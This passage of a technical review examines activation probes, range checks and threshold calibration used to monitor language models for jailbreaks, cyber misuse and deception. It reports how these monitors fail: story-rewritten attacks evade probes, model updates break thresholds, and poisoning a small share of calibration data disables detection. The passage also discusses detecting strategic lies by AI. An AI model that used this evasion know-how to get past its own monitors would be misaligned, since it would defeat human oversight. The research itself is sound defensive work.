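Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues also report doing better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. A range check could similarly use two thresholds, clamping values that are far outside the bounds and recomputing when they are only slightly outside.

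The results on rewritten attacks are much less reassuring. The selected probe missed 42% of them, about twice the share that Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Passing suspicious cases to a second classifier

Anthropic's system uses a probe mainly to decide which conversations need a closer look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for production use, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model with almost no extra computation.

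1. A linear probe reads activations from all of Claude's layers as the model writes. It smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so a single spike is less likely to trigger it.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

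If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With a threshold of 0, the conversation would continue despite the probe's alarm.

In a month-long test on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the probe had refused everything it escalated, there would have been about 110 times as many refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers.

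Combining the probe with a second classifier improves accuracy because the two tend to make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe combined with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than two classifiers combined.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage version without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none about half the time, so the test doesn't show that the new system is more robust than the earlier one, though the savings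 in computation are much clearer.

Anthropic also argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The Gemini results are a reason for caution, since rewriting an attack as a story often got it past the probe. But the two companies tested different probes on different kinds of harm.

OpenAI uses a similar sequence for misbehaviour by its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0 of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Investigation suits an alarm for deception because somebody has to find out what the model did before deciding how to correct it.

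### Accuracy and overhead in cyber-misuse monitoring

Alfano and colleagues wanted a probe that could locate the harmful part of a session, so they labelled separate chunks of each session, such as a request, an action or an explanation. If the model refuses a harmful request, the probe's score should fall again so that the refusal can reach the user.

One study compared otherwise identical probes trained either on a label for each chunk of a session or on one label per session. It measured AUROC only at false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. In one comparison, chunk labels raised this score from 0.641 to 0.900 for locating harmful requests. Session labels were slightly better for detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 compared with 0.947. A system that ends the session on an alarm could therefore use session labels, but one that intervenes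 only in the harmful part needs chunk labels.

At the main setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of benign sessions. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks. Of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56%. On isolated cybersecurity requests, however, three language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

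The probe also flagged 21.0% of the benign chunks in harmful sessions, compared with 0.80% of chunks in wholly benign sessions. Alfano and colleagues inspected some of these apparent false alarms and found that many seemed harmful, so labeling errors may account for some of them.

In the overhead test, the model ran on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users, and each token was held back until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%, but throughput per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe. The 4.8% loss is of the same order as the running time added by Ranger (about 2.4%) and FT2 (3.42%), although the hardware and tasks were very different.

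### Shared software for checks and probes

In Undercurrent, the library Khatri describes, a threshold on the length of an activation vector and a trained probe use the same interface. For both, someone therefore has to decide the same things about what happens when the monitor itself is slow or broken.

An operator can run a monitor inline, where it can stop the reply, or in the background, where it only records results. If an inline monitor crashes or exceeds a set time limit, the system either lets the reply continue (failing open) or aborts it (failing closed). Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitoring and failing closed where unchecked text would be worse than a truncated reply. A car that makes an emergency stop after a NaN also fails closed.

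After five failures in a row, a circuit breaker switches the monitor to a simpler mode and logs a warning. In that mode the library waits for the monitor with no time limit, so it isn't clear how the switch helps if the monitor hangs.

Background monitors can fall behind the model. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token. When the library dropped the excess activations, the monitor processed only about half of them. When the library waited for the monitor instead, it processed all of them, but throughput fell by 53%.

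Measuring a vector's length took about 24 microseconds per activation, and running a small neural network took about 160. Eight such networks added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the generation time. These figures come from GPT-2, a small language model, on a laptop processor. Khatri has not measured the overhead on GPUs, where tokens take less time to generate and the overhead could be a larger share of that time. Wrynx, the company that wrote the library, ran these tests itself.

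Undercurrent can only abort a reply, so it could run Ranger's range check but not its repair, which changes activations. Khatri plans to add ways of doing that.

Intel's OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, had a feature that repaired out-of-range activations. According to OpenVINO's *Protecting Deep Learning Model through Range Supervision*, the feature added a clamp after each supported activation function. By default, it took the bounds from 300 images, far fewer than the 143,000 ImageNet images in the safety case. Bounds from so few images will clip normal values more often.

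Intel deprecated the feature in version 2023.0, along with the optimisation tool that contained it. In the notice, Intel recommends another tool for quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits) but names no replacement for range supervision. It gives no technical reason for dropping the clamp, so the deprecation isn't evidence that the method failed.

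## Where calibrated envelopes fail

An activation envelope is useful only if bad computation produces activations outside it and normal computation produces activations inside it. Either condition can fail, and even when both mostly hold, too many checks or poor reference data can make the alarms useless.

| What goes wrong | Remedies tried |
|---|---|
| Harmful computation stays inside the envelope | exact arithmetic checks, a second network, probes trained on labels |
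| Normal computation leaves the envelope | recording the bounds or threshold again after a change |
| Many checks, or very rare events, make most alarms false | one combined test per input, a second stage of review |
| The reference data contain the behaviour sought | having people check the most suspicious reference examples |
| Inputs or training adapt to the monitor | adding known attacks to the calibration data |

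### Harmful computation inside the envelope

In a quantised network, a fault may be unable to push a value out of range. The range check that missed every failure in *DeepDyve* was protecting an image classifier that stores numbers as 8-bit integers. Suppose a layer's normal values run from 0 to 6, and engineers spread the 256 codes evenly over that range. Flipping the top bit of code 20 gives code 148, so 0.47 becomes 3.48. The new value is more than seven times the correct one but still in range. The check's 10% margin raises its upper bound to 6.6, and no code stands for a number above 6.

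Such faults can still do great damage. *DeepDyve* cites an attack that cut a quantised ResNet-18's accuracy from 68.9% to 0.1% by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits.

The remedy in *DeepDyve* is to run a much smaller checker network on the same input. If the two networks disagree, the large one runs again and the system accepts its new answer. The extra computation is roughly the checker's relative size plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree. A checker 5% as large that agrees 92% of the time adds 5% + 8% = 13%, while one 1% as large that agrees 80% of the time adds 21% because it causes more reruns. In tests, the method removed up to 90% of the risk, measured by weighting each error by how dangerous it was, for about 10% extra computation. It suits classifiers better than language models, because classifiers' answers are easy to compare, while two language models rarely write the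 same reply even when both are working properly.

Integer arithmetic also makes exact checks possible, because it involves no rounding. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) applies a technique from error-correcting codes, in which mismatched check values identify the error. The tests flipped bits in the running totals of matrix multiplications in a medical language model with 8 billion parameters. Flips in the lowest 24 bits had no effect. In one group of higher bits, flips changed only 5.8% of the model's answers to exam questions but altered the generated text in 84.9% of trials. The method detected and exactly corrected every single-bit error in its tests, without using a recorded range.

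None of this helps with a fluent false answer, which involves no hardware fault. The activations are also likely to stay in their usual range. Language models learn from text that includes fiction, mistakes and lies, so writing a false sentence is a normal task for them. Normalisation limits the vector's scale whether the text is true or false. And the choice between two answers can depend on modest changes in many activations rather than an extreme value in any of them.

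Evidence from honest mistakes supports this. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) tested two language models on 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly answer "Chicago" because it has learned to associate Obama strongly with Chicago. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise, as when the model guesses a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about.

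| Llama-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Length of the subject's activation vector, relative to correct answers | about 1 | down to about 0.95 |
| AUROC of existing detectors | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Refusals after training the model to refuse | 33% | 82% |

The vectors were no longer than usual for either kind of error, and they were slightly shorter for the kind that is easier to detect. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about famous subjects and 1% of answers about obscure ones. These results are averages over mistakes rather than lies, and Cheang and colleagues didn't test range checks on individual neurons. A lying model may also represent the true answer, which could leave a trace that a mistake doesn't.

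The argument would be wrong if some statistic, with limits set only on varied honest text, flagged lies on new topics at a low false positive rate. The prompts for lies and honest answers would have to be similar, because otherwise the statistic might reflect only an instruction to lie.

The best candidate so far comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*. The method stacks the activation vectors of all the tokens into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. Then

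residual rank = 1 − (sum of the eight largest singular values) / (sum of all of them)

If the eight largest add up to 70 out of 100, the residual rank is 0.3. A higher residual rank means the activations are spread over more directions. Nyoma averaged it over the layers and compared honest answers with lies the model told because the prompt set up a role-play.

| Model | Honest answers | Genuine mistakes | Instructed lies |
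|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.279 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.300 |

The lie had the higher score for all 40 facts on Qwen and all 34 on Phi. If this held more generally, an upper limit on this score could catch lies without labelled examples.

However, only the lying prompts contained the role-play instruction, which also made them longer. Nyoma controlled for length on a smaller Qwen model by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts. This raised their score from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below 0.238 for lies. But a repeated word probably adds less variety to the activations than a real instruction, so the control may be too weak. Most of the tests also compared two answers to the same question, which is easier than judging one answer against a fixed limit. On the smallest model, genuine mistakes also raised the score.

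A better experiment would need lies that everyone agrees are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons:

- The behaviour may be a learned reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
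- A model playing a deceptive character may just be following instructions.
- A prompt may change what the model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere.

Researchers can test whether a model lies by reflex by changing the cues about what the listener believes and seeing whether the model adapts. By this standard, the lies in *Rift* are weak evidence about strategic deception, regardless of the results. Smith and colleagues think it helps to study falsehoods instead of intent, or to take labels from a model's written reasoning, but doubt either is enough.

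Mahalanobis distance uses correlations between activations, and trained probes use labels, so both can catch some of what a range check misses. However, a probe can still fail to distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer.

### Normal computation outside the envelope

Recorded maximums come with a simple guarantee. Suppose an engineer records n values, and a new value then arrives from the same source, independently of the others. Each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so

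chance that the new value exceeds the recorded maximum ≤ 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, and it fits Ranger's results on VGG16 surprisingly well. With 15 ReLU layers and 186,056 reference images, it allows an average of at most about four violations in 50,000 similar images (50,000 × 15 / 186,057), and Chen and colleagues found five.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a more general version that works with any anomaly score:

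p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 2 of 99 reference scores are higher than the new one, p is 0.03. Flagging every input with p at or below 0.05 gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

This rate is an average over all the reference sets an engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a worse one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore calculates how many normal cases are needed to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5%. If the threshold is the highest score among n normal cases, the chance that it is too low to meet this target is at most 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. For a 1% false alarm rate, the same calculation requires 299 cases. One of Gao's four benchmarks had only 23 independent normal cases, so the procedure set no threshold for it.

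More reference data from the old source doesn't help when new inputs come from a different one. A change of topic is enough to make the bounds fail. For example, Sun and colleagues clipped normal activations in OPT-6.7B when they took bounds from the wrong dataset. Gao found the same problem with a probe on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents read tool outputs that contain planted instructions. With 100 normal cases for calibration, the procedure certified a false alarm rate below 8.92%. On new tasks, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 normal cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a result that bad.

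Longer contexts break the guarantee even when individual tokens have the same distribution of values. Suppose the reference data are 990 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, and the monitor uses the highest value in each prompt. A new prompt of the same length exceeds the recorded maximum about 0.1% of the time. A prompt of 10,000 tokens has ten times as many chances to exceed it, which raises the rate to 1%. Real long prompts also differ from short ones in content, and Kramár and colleagues note that long contexts and conversations with many turns are difficult for language models as well as for probes.

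Updating a model can change its activations even when the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the model with a later version but kept each probe and its threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

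| Update | Change in false positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | from 1.01% to 15.12% | from 39.6% to 79.1% | from 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | down by about 95% | from 73.8% to 36.5% | from 0.978 to 0.973 |

AUROC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three benign prompts score 0, 1 and 2, two harmful ones score 3 and 4, and the threshold is 2.5. If an update adds 1 to every score, the order stays the same, but the monitor now flags one of the benign prompts.

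A deployer can detect this by running stored benign prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim estimate the new false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 1% of benign prompts score above a threshold of 2.33. If the update changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimate rises to about 6.4%. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A check based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

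Recalibrating the threshold on the stored prompts returned the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons with a reported rate. This recalibration requires no new labels. Engineers can re-record the bounds of a range check in the same way.

A new threshold can't help if the probe's direction no longer fits the model. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), quantisation leaves most probes intact, but fine-tuning often makes them outdated. The information usually survives in a slightly different direction, so mapping the new activations back to the old ones can sometimes restore the probe without labels. The threshold still needs checking afterwards, because one of the two mappings Shire and Kim tried left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tested.

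Another approach is to build probes that transfer between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) uses anchored probes, which represent an activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of examples. When both the model and the dataset changed, these probes reached an average AUROC of 0.861 on trivia questions. On toxic text, they reached 0.796 when transferred in one direction between two datasets but only 0.651 in the other. An operator would still have to set a threshold for the new model.

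### Many checks and rare events

Even a very low false alarm rate per check can be too high for a language model. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 values per layer, writing a response of 1,000 tokens, produces

32 × 4,096 × 1,000 = 131,072,000 values

If one normal value in 100 million is out of bounds, a normal response triggers 1.3 false alarms on average. If false alarms were independent, 73% of normal responses would have at least one. They probably cluster, so fewer responses would be affected, but each affected response would have more of them.

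Collecting more data can fix this, but it takes a lot of data. By the 1/(n + 1) rule, recorded maximums reach a violation rate of one in 100 million after about 100 million reference tokens. Lowering the average to one false alarm per 1,000 responses would take about 131 billion tokens.

Probes have a milder version of the problem when they check an agent repeatedly. If each check has a false alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao calculates that with a 5% rate per check, this chance is 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

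The remedy is to calibrate on whole responses or tasks. An engineer can record only the highest score in each reference response and compare a new response's highest score with those. The false alarm rate then applies to the whole response, however many checks it contains. But this raises the threshold, so the method misses more real problems. In Gao's AgentDojo test, each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms per case, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

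Taking the highest score makes sense only if the scores are comparable, but neurons have different ranges. In *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) solve this for image networks by converting activations to p-values. Their method, MaSF, takes the maximum of each channel's feature map and calculates how unusual that maximum is for the predicted class. It combines the channels' p-values within each layer using Simes' test, then combines the results across layers using Fisher's method.

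For m p-values sorted from smallest to largest, Simes' test takes the lowest value of m × pᵢ / i. Fisher's test adds up the logarithms of all the p-values. The two are good at finding different patterns:

| Four p-values | Combined by Simes | Combined by Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.075 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.018 |

Simes' test responds more to one very unusual value, like the peak shift from a memory fault, while Fisher's responds more to many slightly unusual ones, like the bulk shift from a noisy image. Fisher's test assumes that the p-values are independent, but those from neighbouring layers are not. To guarantee the false alarm rate, Haroush and colleagues calibrate the final score on separate images that the network hasn't trained on, which accounts for the dependence.

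Combining the checks doesn't help when the event they're meant to detect is very rare. Suppose one response in 100,000 is deceptive, and a monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Among 100,000 responses, it catches 0.95 deceptive ones on average and wrongly flags about 1,000 normal ones.

A statistical correction can limit the share of flagged responses that are false alarms, but it needs a lot of reference data. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits this share on average when used with their p-values. To keep the share below 10% when checking 100,000 responses, the procedure would flag a lone suspicious response only if its p-value was at most one in a million. With n reference responses, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so flagging that response would require about a million reference responses.

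A second stage of review is more practical. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, about 11 false alarms would remain for each true one.

### Contaminated reference data and adaptive attackers

All these calculations assume that the reference data contain only normal behaviour. As with poisoned training images, any bad behaviour already in the data counts as normal, and one bad example is enough to raise a recorded maximum. If 999 normal responses score at most 3 and an unnoticed deceptive one scores 8, the maximum becomes 8, and similar deception will pass unless it scores higher.

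A percentile threshold is reliable only if few of the examples used to set it are bad. Shire and Kim tested this on a probe whose threshold they reset using 1,000 stored prompts. At a 1% target, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. They replaced 1% of the stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful ones, which filled the top ten places. The probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

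Accidental contamination does less damage. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that it usually makes a detector raise fewer false alarms than intended and miss more anomalies. They tested several ways of cleaning the data, using small photographs as the normal class and six other kinds of image as anomalies. The table gives the results when 5% of the reference data were anomalies and the target false alarm rate was 1%.

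| Reference data | False alarm rate | Anomalies caught, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| All anomalies removed (ideal case) | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Highest-scoring 5% removed without checking | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 highest-scoring examples checked, confirmed anomalies removed | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Only the normal examples among 50 chosen at random | 0% | 0 |

Removing the highest-scoring examples without checking them catches the most anomalies, but it also removes rare normal examples, so the false alarm rate is more than three times the target. Calibrating on the small clean set catches nothing, because with at most 50 examples the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, about 2%, which is above the 1% threshold. Checking the 50 most suspicious examples gets most of the possible benefit with the same amount of labelling.

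This remedy works only if the detector already gives bad examples high scores and reviewers can recognise those examples as bad. Both conditions are doubtful for deception. If the detector gives a model's lies low scores, they won't be among the 50 examples that reviewers check, and reviewers may label a convincing lie as honest.

Raghuram and colleagues note that most detectors of anomalous inputs fail against attackers who know how the detectors work. Range checks and probes can both be evaded by inputs or training adapted to them.
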